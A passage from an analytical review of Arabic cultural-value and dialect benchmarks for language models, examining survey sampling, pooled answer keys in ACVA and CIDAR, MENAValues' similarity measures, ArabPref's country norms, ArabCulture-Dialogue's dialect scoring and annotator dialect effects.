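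The 21 Schwartz portraits in the European Social Survey have a better record. Wightman and colleagues cite two studies that found metric invariance across countries. Metric invariance is enough for comparing relationships between variables, but comparing the countries' average answers would require scalar invariance.

### Old answers and memorized answers

According to European Values Study's *New dataset versions*, the World Values Survey closed Wave 7 in April 2024 with a final update that included Indian data from 2023. Most of the wave's interviews are older, so a benchmark that uses Wave 7 in late 2026 compares new models with what people thought several years ago.

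An old survey is a riskier reference point for political questions than for religious ones. In the Arab Opinion Index, the average share of people who thought their country was headed in the right direction rose from 42% in 2022 to 57% in 2024–25, and Moroccan support for recognizing Israel fell from 20% to 6% in the same period. But the share of people who call themselves religious changed little between 2011 and 2022.

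Wightman and colleagues also consider it highly likely that current models have memorized the World Values Survey's questions and results, since both have been public for decades. This is plausible, but the effect has not been measured. Memorization would distort scores most when a prompt names a country, because a model asked to predict an average Egyptian's answer could score well by repeating Egypt's published result, even if it would do poorly on questions the survey never asked.

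The next wave would help with both problems, but it is slow to arrive. It began in January 2024 with Canada and Thailand, and in January 2025 World Values Survey (2025) listed Egypt and Morocco among the countries where fieldwork was under way or about to start. Investigators have to raise the money for their own country's fieldwork. The wave was originally scheduled to run to 2026, but according to Alexander's project report it will finish at the end of 2028. In Europe, where the organization works with the European Values Study, interviews began in the first country in December 2025, according to European Values Study's *Survey 2026*. As of June 2026, World Values Survey had not announced a release of the new data on its news page.

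The planned Wave 8 questionnaire repeats about 60% of the Wave 7 questionnaire, or roughly 150 items, according to IPSA's *New Topics for Inclusion into the World Values Survey-8 (2023-2026) Questionnaire*. The repeated items will allow a direct test for memorization, because a model that memorized Wave 7 should stay closer to the old figures than to the new ones where a country's answers have changed. Until the Wave 8 data are out, the 2024–25 Arab Opinion Index is a more recent source for Arab countries, and Arab Barometer scheduled its Wave IX data release for fall 2026.

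### Volunteers

The margin-of-error formula is valid only for probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Large surveys don't always meet this standard. According to the fieldwork rules listed by IHSN, a network that catalogues household surveys, the World Values Survey allowed some countries to use quota sampling in its 1981–2008 waves. In quota sampling, interviewers look for a set number of people of each type.

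Datasets of people's preferences among model replies, such as PRISM, usually rely on recruited volunteers. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* points out that only 51 of PRISM's 1,500 participants live in the Middle East. Of those, 47 live in Israel, two in Turkey, one in Sudan and one in Kuwait. Fourteen of the 1,500 participants described themselves as Middle Eastern or Arab.

For 14 people, the formula gives a margin of error of ±26 points. That is too optimistic, because the formula accounts only for chance in random sampling, and these 14 weren't a random sample. Volunteers for AI research may be younger, better educated or more comfortable with technology than their compatriots, and recruiting more of them in the same way wouldn't remove the difference. Weighting can't remove it either when the sample has nobody from some categories. For example, PRISM has only one resident of Kuwait, who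 can't represent both the young and the old there at any weight.

PRISM can still show how preferences vary among the people who took part. Its creators found that American participants asked models about abortion more than others did. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* notes that this kind of finding leaves out Arabs. It recommends that developers learn which topics Arabic speakers in different regions want to discuss with a model, instead of assuming, for instance, that religion interests all of them.

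## What do Arabic value benchmarks treat as Arab culture?

Amr Keleg's *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* challenges the assumption that all Arabs share one culture. The paper describes two opposed views of Arab identity. Arab nationalism, which gained ground in the 20th century, aims to unify the Arab countries, and Islam, the majority religion, also encourages a sense of unity. The opposing view puts national identity first. Some who hold it avoid calling themselves Arab and identify instead with the ancient Egyptians, Assyrians, Babylonians or Amazigh.

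Keleg treats these views as extremes and accepts that Arabs share many norms. But a benchmark maker who writes one answer key for "Arab culture" adopts the first view, often without saying so. Keleg cites a survey of more than 90 papers on culture in language models, none of which explained how it turned the idea of culture into something measurable.

### Facts by country, values for everyone

Makers of Arabic datasets about cultural facts usually choose material country by country. According to Keleg's survey of datasets, ArabicMMLU takes exam questions from schools in eight Arab countries, AraDICE-Culture has 30 questions for each of six countries, and Henna has ten images from each of 11. The two datasets that Keleg classifies under values, CIDAR and ACVA, instead have one set of answers for all Arabs. Separate answers are needed more for values than for facts, because the right answer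 to a question about family duties depends on whose family it is, while the date of Algeria's independence day is the same whoever answers.

The paper makes four recommendations:

1. Recruit research teams from different Arab regions.
2. Find out which topics people in each region want to discuss with a model.
3. Find out which language they prefer for it. The same person may want Standard Arabic for one purpose, a local dialect for another, and French or English for a third.
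4. Collect training data that represents the differences between Arabic speakers.

These steps would bring more kinds of people into a dataset, but they don't settle what to do when those people disagree. If a diverse team voted on each item and kept only the majority answer, it would still produce a single reference point.

### ACVA and CIDAR

ACVA (Arabic Cultural Value Alignment) is a set of over 8,000 true/false statements on 50 topics. The developers of AceGPT, an Arabic language model, used a GPT model to write the statements. One of them, that men and women can sit together in cafes in Arab culture, is marked false in the answer key.

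The key marks another statement, that Arabs consider Islam an integral part of their cultural identity, as "true". Keleg objects that not all Arabs are Muslims and not all Muslims see their identity this way, and suggests writing "most Arabs". That would fix this statement, which is already defensible as a generalization. The cafe statement is harder to fix because its key is wrong for some countries, and adding "in some Arab countries" would change the correct answer to "true".

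CIDAR, a collection of 10,000 Arabic instructions and replies, comes with a multiple-choice test called CIDAR-MCQ-100. One item is about what men wear to a family gathering. The options are casual trousers and a T-shirt, shorts and a polo shirt, a formal shirt and trousers, and a jellabiya and ghutra (a long robe and a headscarf). The robe and headscarf are scored as correct. Another item is about what the speaker used to eat kabsa, a spiced rice dish, and the correct answer is "my hand" rather than a spoon. Keleg notes that these answers apply mostly to Gulf countries. The kabsa answer is easier to defend because the dish comes from the Gulf, whereas the clothing item doesn't indicate any country.

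When an item's key is wrong for a country, as with the cafe statement for Beirut or Tunis, a model that answers accurately gets no credit, while a model that guesses is marked right half the time. The effect on the total score depends on how many such items there are, which nobody has counted. Keleg names five ACVA topics as especially subjective or dependent on the country, including clothing, daily life and the influence of Islam. If all 50 topics are equally large, these five contain about 800 statements. If half of their keys were wrong for Lebanon, a model with perfect knowledge of Lebanon would lose five percentage points overall, while a model that had learned the stereotype would lose none, so a developer choosing between them by ACVA score would pick the less accurate one.

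Keleg calls the two CIDAR items cherry-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is there. CIDAR's creators acknowledge that its replies may reflect its contributors' views.

ACVA is not part of Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), a more recent collection of Arabic tests that relies largely on exam questions. But treating Arabic speakers as one group is still common. For *Towards Inclusive Arabic LLMs*, eleven experts judged whether more than 2,500 exam questions were culturally appropriate for Arabic speakers in general. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) introduces AraBehave, which tests models' alignment with "Arabic-speaking communities". Native speakers rated six models' answers to 1,623 prompts, with three ratings per answer and 29,214 in total. Human ratings improve on a GPT model's opinion of Arab culture, but three Moroccans might rate an answer differently from three Saudis.

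### Missing answers in MENAValues

MENAValues is based on survey data and has a separate reference point for each country. Zahraei and Asgari also keep the full response distributions, which show disagreement that a mean would hide. For example, 52% of Moroccans agree or strongly agree that women are less corrupt than men, and 48% disagree or strongly disagree, but the mean is just 2.55 on a scale from 1 to 4. When the researchers asked Mistral's model to answer as an average Moroccan, it chose "strongly agree", as only 11% of Moroccans did. Without the persona, it chose "disagree", which is much closer to the mean.

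The benchmark has 864 questions, 291 from the World Values Survey and 573 from the Arab Opinion Index. Asking every question for all 16 countries makes 13,824 combinations of question and country. The World Values Survey covered nine of the countries and the Arab Opinion Index covered 14, so human answers can exist for at most 10,641 combinations. At least 23% of the models' answers therefore have no human answers to compare with.

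The true share is higher, because not every question was asked in every country. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) reuses the part of MENAValues that comes from the Arab Opinion Index, keeping 502 questions with published distributions. Pairing each question with each of the index's 14 countries gives 7,028 combinations, of which 5,831 (83%) have human answers.

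Zahraei and Asgari don't explain how they score the rest. Their formula averages over all questions and requires a human value for each one. They most likely skipped questions without human data, but then the countries' scores are based on different sets of questions. Governance makes up 37% of the questions for Iran and Turkey, about 67% for countries in both surveys, and 82% for countries such as Saudi Arabia that are only in the Arab Opinion Index. A model that is better at predicting opinions on government than on family life would look better aligned with Saudis than with Iranians, even if it predicted both groups equally well on each topic. Comparing countries only on questions with human data for all of them would avoid this.

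Filling the gaps with data from neighbouring countries would be worse, because it would reintroduce pooling. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment* uses similar pooling in a method for aligning models. The method simulates several people from a country, using personas built from World Values Survey data, and combines their answers. Seven of the 14 Arab countries have no such data, so their personas, including Kuwait's, come from the pooled profile of Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia. On MENAValues the method did no better than simple prompting. The pooled personas may have contributed, but the method also failed to beat prompting on a second benchmark.

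### What a similarity of 0.95 allows

Zahraei and Asgari argue that the Middle East and North Africa is a coherent cultural region. They compared response distributions on 291 questions for each pair of the region's nine countries in the World Values Survey. Most pairs had a similarity above 0.95, and Egypt and Tunisia were the closest at 0.980. They conclude that people in the region share a "grammar" of expressing opinions, even where they disagree.

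Their measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance. Squaring makes moderate differences look very small. The table shows this for a question with two options, assuming similarity is 1 minus the divergence in bits.

| Share choosing the first option in each country | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 0.99 |
| 37% and 63% | 0.95 |
| 15% and 85% | 0.61 |

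Two countries can therefore have opposite majorities, 26 points apart, and still have a similarity of 0.95. In one of the paper's examples, 91% of people in Jordan and 63% in Tunisia are very proud of their nationality, but the similarity across all four answer options is 0.91.

Averaging over questions can hide even larger disagreements. If two countries had a similarity of 0.99 on 262 questions, but 15% of people in one country and 85% in the other chose the same answer to each of the other 29, their average similarity would be 0.95. Those 29 questions could include the ones people care about most, such as those about religion and the role of women.

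A claim about a region also needs a comparison with countries outside it, which the paper doesn't provide. On GlobalOpinionQA's question about democracy and the economy, 41% of Americans and 49% of Turks preferred a strong economy. If all other answers are counted as one option, the two countries have a similarity of 0.995, higher than any pair in the regional analysis. One question proves little about Americans and Turks in general, but it shows that a high score isn't evidence of a shared regional culture.

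A shared "grammar" doesn't follow from the numbers either, because the measure compares how many people chose each option, which mixes what people think with how they use the answer scale. The result supports only the claim that, on the average question, these nine populations don't give radically different answers.

Other results in the same appendix suggest real divisions between Arab countries. Zahraei and Asgari used principal component analysis, which reduces each country's many average answers to a few numbers that preserve as much of the differences between countries as possible. In the Arab Opinion Index, Lebanon is at one end of the first component and Qatar and Saudi Arabia are at the other. Algeria is separated from the rest on the second. ACVA's and CIDAR's answer keys fall toward the Gulf end of the first component, which is consistent with Lebanon being one of the countries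 they fit worst.

The researchers also report that countries differ most on economic questions in the World Values Survey, but on social and cultural identity in the Arab Opinion Index. They take this to mean that identity becomes the main division once Iran and Turkey are left out. But by their own classification, none of the index's questions are economic, so economic questions couldn't have shown the largest differences there. Repeating the World Values Survey analysis without Iran and Turkey would test their interpretation properly.

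### One cluster in Arabic

Zahraei and Asgari's plots, made with the same kind of analysis, show that models separate Arab countries when prompted in English but cluster them when prompted in Arabic. In English, Palestine, Mauritania and Qatar tended to stand apart from the rest. Of these, only Qatar is among the countries that stand out in the survey data, so the models mostly separated the wrong countries. The Arabic prompts still named the nationality, so the models had the information needed to distinguish a Jordanian from a Moroccan.

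The prompt's language changed answers even when no country was named. When asked in English whether it is children's duty to care for ill parents, the Aya model chose the neutral midpoint with near certainty, but it strongly agreed when asked in Arabic and Turkish.

The plots could hide differences between the models' answers for different Arab countries, because each plot also includes Iran and Turkey and shows only the two largest patterns of difference. If switching among Arabic, Persian and Turkish changes answers a lot, both patterns will mostly reflect language and obscure smaller differences between Arab countries. Plotting the 14 Arab countries alone would show how much the answers vary among them. The effect of language was also weaker for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite than for the five smaller open models, so it may be weaker still in newer systems.

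Two of those open models, Fanar and ALLaM, specialize in Arabic but scored 73 and 71 overall, below Llama 3.1 at 76. A model made for Arabic speakers is evidently not always closer to their survey answers than a general-purpose one.

Zahraei and Asgari describe their benchmark as a diagnostic tool and warn against treating a high score as a goal. A competition based on the benchmark, proposed in *The MENAValues Shared Task on Cultural and Multilingual Alignment*, would make the score a goal because it asks participants to develop models that accurately reflect the region's documented values.

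### National norms in ArabPref

ArabPref has separate norms for each of the 22 Arab League countries. Liang and colleagues compared them on four subjects that the dataset covers for at least 15 countries. These are some of their examples:

| Subject | Stricter norms | Intermediate norms | More permissive norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Prohibited in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya | Licensed venues only in the UAE and Jordan | Acceptable in most restaurants in Lebanon |
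| Dress | Abaya advised for women in Saudi Arabia | Shoulders and knees covered in Egypt and Algeria | Smart casual in Lebanon |
| Affection in public | No hand-holding in Saudi Arabia or Egypt | Hand-holding but no hugging in the UAE | Hand-holding while walking in Lebanon |
| Greetings | Wait for the elder to initiate contact in Kuwait | Wait for the woman's cue in Sudan and Tunisia | Warm and informal in Lebanon |

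A model that learned Lebanese norms from ArabPref would have good reason to reject ACVA's claim about cafes and CIDAR's choice of clothes, so its extra knowledge would lower its score on those two older tests.

The table combines laws, such as bans on alcohol, with matters of taste. It also draws on travel blogs and embassies, which tell visitors how to avoid giving offence. One of ArabPref's example prompts is from someone who wants to visit a family in Egypt. Cautious advice for guests can be stricter than what residents do or want.

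The travel sources cover only 13 of the 22 countries, plus a few pages about the Arab world in general. For the other nine, including Iraq, Qatar and Somalia, Gemini had to rely on CultureBank, the general pages or its own assumptions. Native-speaker annotators rejected 78% of the candidate test pairs for Somalia and 63% for Djibouti, compared with 15% overall. They rejected only 9% for the other seven countries without their own travel sources, so missing sources can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps Gemini described a generic Arab norm that fits the Horn of Africa badly.

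Differences between annotators may also contribute. The annotators for Egypt accepted all 329 candidates. Liang and colleagues employed 40 annotators and report two or three per country, which would require at least 44 people if nobody covered more than one country. Almost all of the annotators live in their native countries, which is a strength of the dataset, but with so few per country, one strict or lenient annotator can change the norms recorded for that country.

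Annotators checked only the test data. The training data has 15,530 preference pairs in English and the same number in Arabic, including 488 Somali pairs in each language. If these are as unreliable as the Somali candidates for the test, about 380 of the 488 are wrong in each language.

### ArabPref's questions and results

ArabPref's multiple-choice test has 992 questions, each in English and Arabic. The wrong options usually include the opposite behavior and two behaviors from other countries, so a model can't succeed by knowing only what is common across the Arab world. Qwen3.6-Plus scored highest of the four commercial models, with 80.5% in English and 76.5% in Arabic, and GPT-5.4 was close behind. All four did worse in Arabic than in English on the same questions.

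Training on ArabPref helped smaller models only a little on this test. When Liang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ArabPref together with the Arabic part of CARE, its English accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.6%. Training on CARE alone raised it to 67.5%, so adding ArabPref led to about 11 more correct answers. The test covers combinations of country and subject that were not in the training data, so a model that learned Libya's rule on alcohol has to infer something else about Libya. The gains were larger when GPT-4o rated the models' written replies, but GPT-4o compared them with a reference answer, so those ratings also depend on one preferred behavior per situation.

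Liang and colleagues report each model's accuracy across all 22 countries combined, but not for each country. Jordan has 72 questions and Libya has 27, so Jordan counts almost three times as much as Libya in the combined score. A model could get every Libyan question wrong and lose less than three percentage points. Scores for each country would be imprecise, because with 45 questions, the average per country, an accuracy of 75% would have a margin of error of about 13 points. They would still show whether a model fails completely on one country.

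The process of making the test removes most disagreement within a country. Annotators could mark other acceptable answers besides the best one, but were told to try to choose only one. The researchers then kept only questions where the annotators' answers agreed with the existing key. This makes the key more reliable but removes questions on which people in the country might disagree. Some norms still include variation within a country. For example, hand-holding in Tunisia is acceptable for married couples in urban areas, and women in Iraq's holy cities are advised to wear a chador. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may miss regional and local diversity, and plan to add it.

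### One country, one official answer

A benchmark for a single country avoids having to choose between, for example, Lebanese and Saudi norms. For *Saudi-Alignment Benchmark*, Alhassoun, Alkhanen and colleagues (2025) tested six models with 874 questions, 493 on cultural and ethical norms and 381 on subjects such as history and geography. They recognize that norms also vary across Saudi regions and communities, and to reduce that variability they took norms only from official sources, such as the labor law and the public decency regulations. Three Saudi annotators wrote the questions and recorded the source of each answer.

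This approach has the advantage that anyone can check the answer key, and it suits a visitor who asks a model what the law requires. But its target group is the Saudi state rather than Saudis, and the benchmark can't show whether people in Jeddah and Najran agree with the rules or with each other.

The models did much better on norms than on facts. Llama 3.3 got 94% of the norm questions right and GPT-4 got 93%, ahead of the Saudi model ALLaM at 87%. On traditional clothing and food, no model exceeded 53%. Alhassoun and colleagues suggest that some of the norms overlap with values familiar worldwide, such as supporting people with disabilities. If so, a model can score well by following widely shared values, and a high score is weak evidence of alignment with Saudi Arabia in particular. Jais, another Arabic model, got under 1% on one set of multiple-choice questions, which is far below chance,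 so it probably failed to answer in the required format.

An earlier benchmark, SaudiCulture, does distinguish between regions, and only 86 of its 441 questions concern the country as a whole. But its questions are mainly about facts, such as crafts, celebrations and entertainment. Keleg's survey found that benchmarks sort facts by country but pool values across the Arab world. The same pattern appears within Saudi Arabia, with facts sorted by region and values pooled nationally.

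### Araware

ACRPS, the research center that runs the Arab Opinion Index, is developing its own set of tests, called *Araware*. It covers grammar, word meanings and academic knowledge, and has three parts related to values. The first places a model on the two dimensions of the Inglehart-Welzel map, from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. The second checks whether a model agrees equally with paired statements from opposing viewpoints, for example on Palestine and Israel. The third checks for ideological lean in articles the model writes. ACRPS has not yet published results or said which population a model should be close to on the map.

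A position on the map may be a poor measure of Arab values. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tried to place AceGPT, the model that ACVA's creators developed, using ten survey questions in English. AceGPT had no usable position at first. Under more generous rules, it was near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, but none in the Middle East or North Africa. The study attributes such results less to a model's training data than to the short English questionnaire, and leaves open whether other languages or questions would change them. Araware could use more questions in Arabic, but it would still reduce a model's values to two numbers.

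The parts of Araware on values may also reward opposite answers. In the 2024–25 Arab Opinion Index, 87% of respondents opposed recognizing Israel. A model that agreed equally with statements from both sides would pass a test of balance but be far from Arab public opinion. Balance and closeness to public opinion are both reasonable to measure, but a single score combining them would be hard to interpret.

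### The same problem one level down

National benchmarks also pool people with different values, though less than benchmarks that treat all Arabs as one group. On the question about national pride, the share of people who are very proud differs by 28 percentage points between Jordan and Tunisia. Yet if we score the four answers from 1 to 4 and weight both countries equally, the difference between the countries' means accounts for only 9% of the variance in individual answers. The other 91% comes from disagreement among Jordanians and among Tunisians.

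Benchmark makers can examine that disagreement more easily when their reference points come from a population survey. MENAValues and the Arab Opinion Index draw on interviews with thousands of people, whose answers can be grouped by age, religion or region wherever the samples are large enough. ArabPref and the Saudi-Alignment Benchmark don't include answers from a population sample, so their makers would have to ask more people.

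## How well do Arabic benchmarks cover the dialects?

MENAValues and ArabPref keep Moroccans apart from Jordanians, but neither has versions of its questions in Moroccan or Jordanian Arabic. A benchmark can cover a dialect in four ways:

- The questions are in the dialect.
- The questions are about the place where people speak it.
- The model has to answer in it.
- The people who write the questions or judge the answers speak it.

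A benchmark can test a dialect without testing knowledge of the country where it is spoken, and vice versa. A chemistry question in Egyptian Arabic requires no knowledge of Egypt, and a question about Egyptian weddings can be written in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA).

*ArabicMMLU* (2024) has only the second kind of coverage. Its school exam questions are in MSA. Over 6,000 of them come from Jordan but only about 100, or none, from some other countries, mostly because some countries have put their exams online and others haven't. AraDiCE has questions on culture and a much larger part in dialect. According to *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), most of the dialect part is machine translation that people then corrected. *DialectalArabicMMLU* uses human translators for its five dialects, including Emirati. Another benchmark, Alyah, covers only Emirati.

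*AL-QASIDA* (2024) tests whether models can write in dialect, and attributes their difficulties to a preference for Modern Standard Arabic rather than to poor understanding. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) describes one of the AL-QASIDA tasks, which uses sentences from encyclopedia text, everyday phrases, tweets and song lyrics. Each sentence is put into an instruction in the same dialect, and the model should reply in that dialect.

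The table compares these with AraBehave and ArabCulture-Dialogue. AraBehave is the set of open-ended prompts from *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) built ArabCulture-Dialogue from an earlier MSA dataset called ArabCulture.

| Benchmark | Questions in dialect | Questions about a place | Answers in dialect | Speakers involved | Items |
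|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU | No | Exams from 8 countries | No | Exam authors | Over 6,000 from Jordan alone |
| AraDiCE | Egyptian, Syrian, Gulf | 6 countries | In some tasks | Editors of machine translations | 45,000 in dialect, 180 on culture |
| AL-QASIDA | 8 country dialects | No | Yes | Translators of the instructions | Up to 400 per dialect in the task above |
| DialectalArabicMMLU | 5 dialects | No | No | Translators | About 3,000 per dialect |
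| ArabCulture | No | 13 countries | No | Question writers | 3,482 |
| ArabCulture-Dialogue | 13 country dialects | 13 countries | Yes | 2 writers per country | 3,471 dialogues, each in MSA and dialect |
| AraBehave | Some | No | No | Raters from 5 countries, not matched to dialect | 1,623 |

Of the seven benchmarks, only AraDiCE and ArabCulture-Dialogue offer something in all four respects. But just 180 of AraDiCE's questions are about particular countries, and software judges most of the answers in ArabCulture-Dialogue. Only AraBehave is mainly about values. *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise finds only a limited number of serious efforts to test cultural alignment and dialectal diversity.

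Benchmark developers also make assumptions about what people want to use a dialect for. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* describes a team that adapted ArabicMMLU to Moroccan Arabic and discarded questions it considered too technical for users of that dialect. The team may have been right about how Moroccans use the dialect, but its test can't show whether a model can explain physics in Moroccan Arabic.

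### How ArabCulture-Dialogue works

*AI can spot the right answer at an Emirati wedding* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where most of the researchers work, describes one of the dialogues. A man carries an incense burner among the guests at a wedding in the UAE, and a visitor asks what he is doing. The right reply is that he is perfuming the guests to honor them, and the wrong ones are that he is disinfecting the hall or putting on a folk performance.

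An OpenAI model wrote the first draft of each dialogue in MSA. Working without AI, 26 native speakers, two per country, then corrected the drafts, translated them into natural speech in their own dialects, and checked each other's translations. All had lived in their country for more than ten years. In early versions, the right answer was often longer than the others or began with a phrase that gave it away, so the annotators rewrote the three options to match in length and tone.

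The dialogues have about six turns each and cover 12 areas of daily life, including food, weddings, parenting and death. They mostly concern customs, so a model can know all the customs and still answer questions about divorce or democracy in ways that few people in the country would. Only 40% of the dialogues concern customs specific to one country. The figure ranges from 6% for Jordan to 75% for Yemen, so a high score on the Jordanian dialogues mostly reflects knowledge of customs that Jordan shares with other countries.

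Al Kautsar and colleagues set the models three tasks.

In one task, the model picks the culturally fitting reply from three options. When the prompt didn't name the country, GPT-5 got 94.3% right in MSA and 94.8% in dialect, although MBZUAI writes that every model did worse in dialect. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94.2% and 93.9%. Smaller models tended to lose more accuracy. Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, fell from 67.1% in MSA to 60.9% in dialect. On customs specific to Morocco, it fell from 72.8% to 48.5%, even though the prompt named the country.

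The model translates dialogues between Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and dialect. The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. GPT-5 scored 0.434 when translating into MSA and 0.276 when translating into dialect. Part of this gap comes from the measure, because dialects have no standard spelling and a correct word doesn't count as a match if the human translation spells it differently.

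The model continues a conversation by adding one line in a named country's dialect. GPT-5, acting as judge, gave its own lines 0.956 out of 1 for quality, but GlotLID, a language identification program, recognized the right country's dialect in only 45.4% of them. It recognized the right dialect in 50.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lines.

Both companies have since released several newer models, so these scores describe an earlier generation.

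### Zero for four countries

The table shows how often GlotLID recognized the right dialect in the output of GPT-5, and in that of Gemma 2 before and after the researchers trained it on the dialogues.

| Country | GPT-5 | Gemma 2 before training | Gemma 2 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 98.8% | 18.2% | 56.3% |
| Egypt | 90.8% | 68.2% | 50.6% |
| Tunisia | 89.3% | 8.4% | 20.9% |
| Syria | 73.3% | 22.4% | 19.4% |
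| Lebanon | 72.9% | 27.9% | 17.5% |
| Palestine | 61.0% | 21.1% | 19.9% |
| Jordan | 55.2% | 17.2% | 15.3% |
| Saudi Arabia | 51.1% | 21.7% | 18.7% |
| Algeria | 4.5% | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| Libya, Sudan, UAE, Yemen | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every model with published country results scored exactly zero on the same four countries, including three models that the researchers had trained on those countries' dialects. The zeros are probably a measurement error. Al Kautsar and colleagues explain that GlotLID's labels don't match their list of countries. GlotLID often labels Emirati replies as Najdi, the dialect of central Saudi Arabia, even when they are clearly Gulf speech. Without the four countries, GPT-5's average rises from 45% to 66%.

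Scoring by region gives similar results. GPT-5's replies for the four North African countries count as North African 93% of the time, although Algeria scores 4.5% and Libya zero on the strict measure. GlotLID must therefore have labeled most Algerian and Libyan replies as another North African dialect. We don't know whether an Algerian would also mistake them for Moroccan or Tunisian. Running GlotLID on the lines that the native speakers wrote would be an easy way to check its accuracy, but the paper doesn't report such a test. If GlotLID recognized only 60% of those lines, we could hardly expect a model to score higher.

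The judge's scores have the opposite problem of being too generous. When GPT-5 graded translations into dialect, it gave its own an average of 4.53 out of 5, Gemini's 4.19 and the native speakers' 3.86. The human translations may well have flaws, since Al Kautsar and colleagues say some still sound like translated MSA. But a high score from a judge that rates two models' dialect above that of native speakers is weak evidence that a reply sounds authentic. The researchers compared the judge with human raters in four dialects, but only on meaning and fluency, not on whether the dialect was right.

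Training raised Gemma's Moroccan score from 18.2% to 56.3%, which Al Kautsar and colleagues attribute to Moroccan's distinctive vocabulary. Tunisian also improved, but the other seven countries with nonzero scores got worse, including Egyptian, which lost almost 18 points. The average over all the dialogues rose only from 16.4% to 17.0%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would miss both the Moroccan gain and the Egyptian loss.

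### One dialect per country

ArabCulture-Dialogue treats each country as having one dialect. Al Kautsar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, most clearly for Saudi Arabia, where Najdi is prominent in the center, Hijazi is prominent in the west, and speech in the east resembles that of the UAE. Two annotators split each country's dialogues, so if one Saudi annotator came from Riyadh and the other from Jeddah, "Saudi dialect" would mean Najdi in half of the dialogues and Hijazi in the rest.

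Dialect data for areas smaller than a country has existed for years. MADAR, a collection of everyday phrases translated into the dialects of 25 cities, has separate versions for Riyadh and Jeddah, and for Cairo, Alexandria and Aswan. The NADI dialect identification competitions supplied data labeled by province, covering 100 provinces in 21 countries. A benchmark with only one Egyptian version misses the differences between dialects within Egypt.

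*Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) compares two Egyptian dialects, that of Cairo and the less prestigious one of Upper Egypt, in the south. Its test sentences come in matched sets. In one set, a character says "Didn't you tell me once that your mother was dead?", and the Cairene and southern versions differ only in the first consonant of the word for "tell". A third version has a nonsense form in the same place. Since the two dialect versions mean the same thing, meaning can't explain any difference in how a model reacts to them. The nonsense version helps to show whether any unfamiliar spelling would have the same effect. A model could give someone from Upper Egypt worse answers than a Cairene and still get an excellent score on a national "Egyptian" benchmark.

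Country labels can also be too narrow, because many sentences are valid in the dialects of several countries. For *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (2025), 33 annotators from 11 Arab countries judged whether sentences were valid in their own country's dialects. The study challenges the assumption that only short sentences can belong to more than one dialect. If a sentence is equally natural in Amman and Damascus, a program that must choose one label may label it Syrian, and a model asked for Jordanian then loses credit for a good Jordanian sentence. This probably contributes to the middling scores for Jordan, Palestine, Lebanon and Syria, whose dialects are close to one another.

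### When annotators misread a dialect

The fourth kind of coverage, speakers of the dialect, matters most for benchmarks that rely on human judgments. *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic* (Bergman and Diab, 2022) compares the distance between Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic to that between Spanish and Romanian. Some expressions have different meanings in different dialects. A Levantine phrase that wishes someone good health means "go to hell" in Morocco, and a common Moroccan slur is the name of a style of singing in Yemen.

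Bergman and Diab, who worked at Meta, studied how this affects the labeling of hate speech. They collected about 3,000 Facebook texts from each of ten Arab countries. Annotators living in Morocco had labeled each text as hateful or harmless, and experts from the text's country then relabeled it. The Morocco-based annotators were more lenient toward Moroccan texts than toward texts from any other country except Saudi Arabia. They also matched the experts' labels most often on Moroccan texts, at 87%.

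Bergman and Diab offer two explanations. The annotators may have missed jokes and idioms that make foreign texts harmless, or they may have given fellow Moroccans the benefit of the doubt. The Saudi exception is not decisive. It seems to fit the first explanation, because 31% of the Saudi texts were in MSA, which the annotators could read, but the annotators were still stricter with the Algerian texts, 27% of which were in MSA. The 87% is not decisive either, because the Moroccan texts may have been easier to label. Moroccan experts agreed with one another 92% of the time, compared with 64% for Egyptian experts.

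In *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024) looked for the same problem in 15 public datasets whose makers had assigned texts to annotators without regard to dialect. They used a program to score each text from 0 (pure Modern Standard Arabic) to 1 (strongly dialectal), sorted the texts into ten bins by score, and calculated for each bin how often all annotators of a text agreed.

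Twelve of the datasets covered tasks such as detecting sarcasm, offensive language or sentiment. In eight of these, agreement between annotators fell clearly as texts became more dialectal. In the other three datasets, annotators had to name the dialect. They agreed more on strongly dialectal texts, which contain more clues to where the writer is from.

The decline was most consistent for texts that the majority had labeled harmless, neutral or not sarcastic. Keleg and colleagues suggest that a reader has to understand the whole text to be sure it is harmless, but can call it offensive after recognizing a single insult. Even full agreement therefore doesn't prove that the annotators understood the text. For example, all three annotators of one strongly dialectal comment called it hate speech, perhaps only because it contained the standard Arabic for "you insect".

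The study had no information about which dialects the annotators spoke. Misunderstanding is a likely cause of the decline, but people also discuss more personal and emotional matters in dialect than in MSA, and such texts may be harder to judge in any language.

### Do native speakers recognize sarcasm better?

Abu Farha and Magdy (2022), in *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, recorded the annotators' dialects. They used 1,400 sentences whose writers had stated whether they were being sarcastic, so the annotators' labels could be checked against a right answer. Each sentence got five labels from a pool of 22 annotators. Abu Farha and Magdy conclude that people tend to perform better on their own dialect and others they know, and recommend hiring native speakers.

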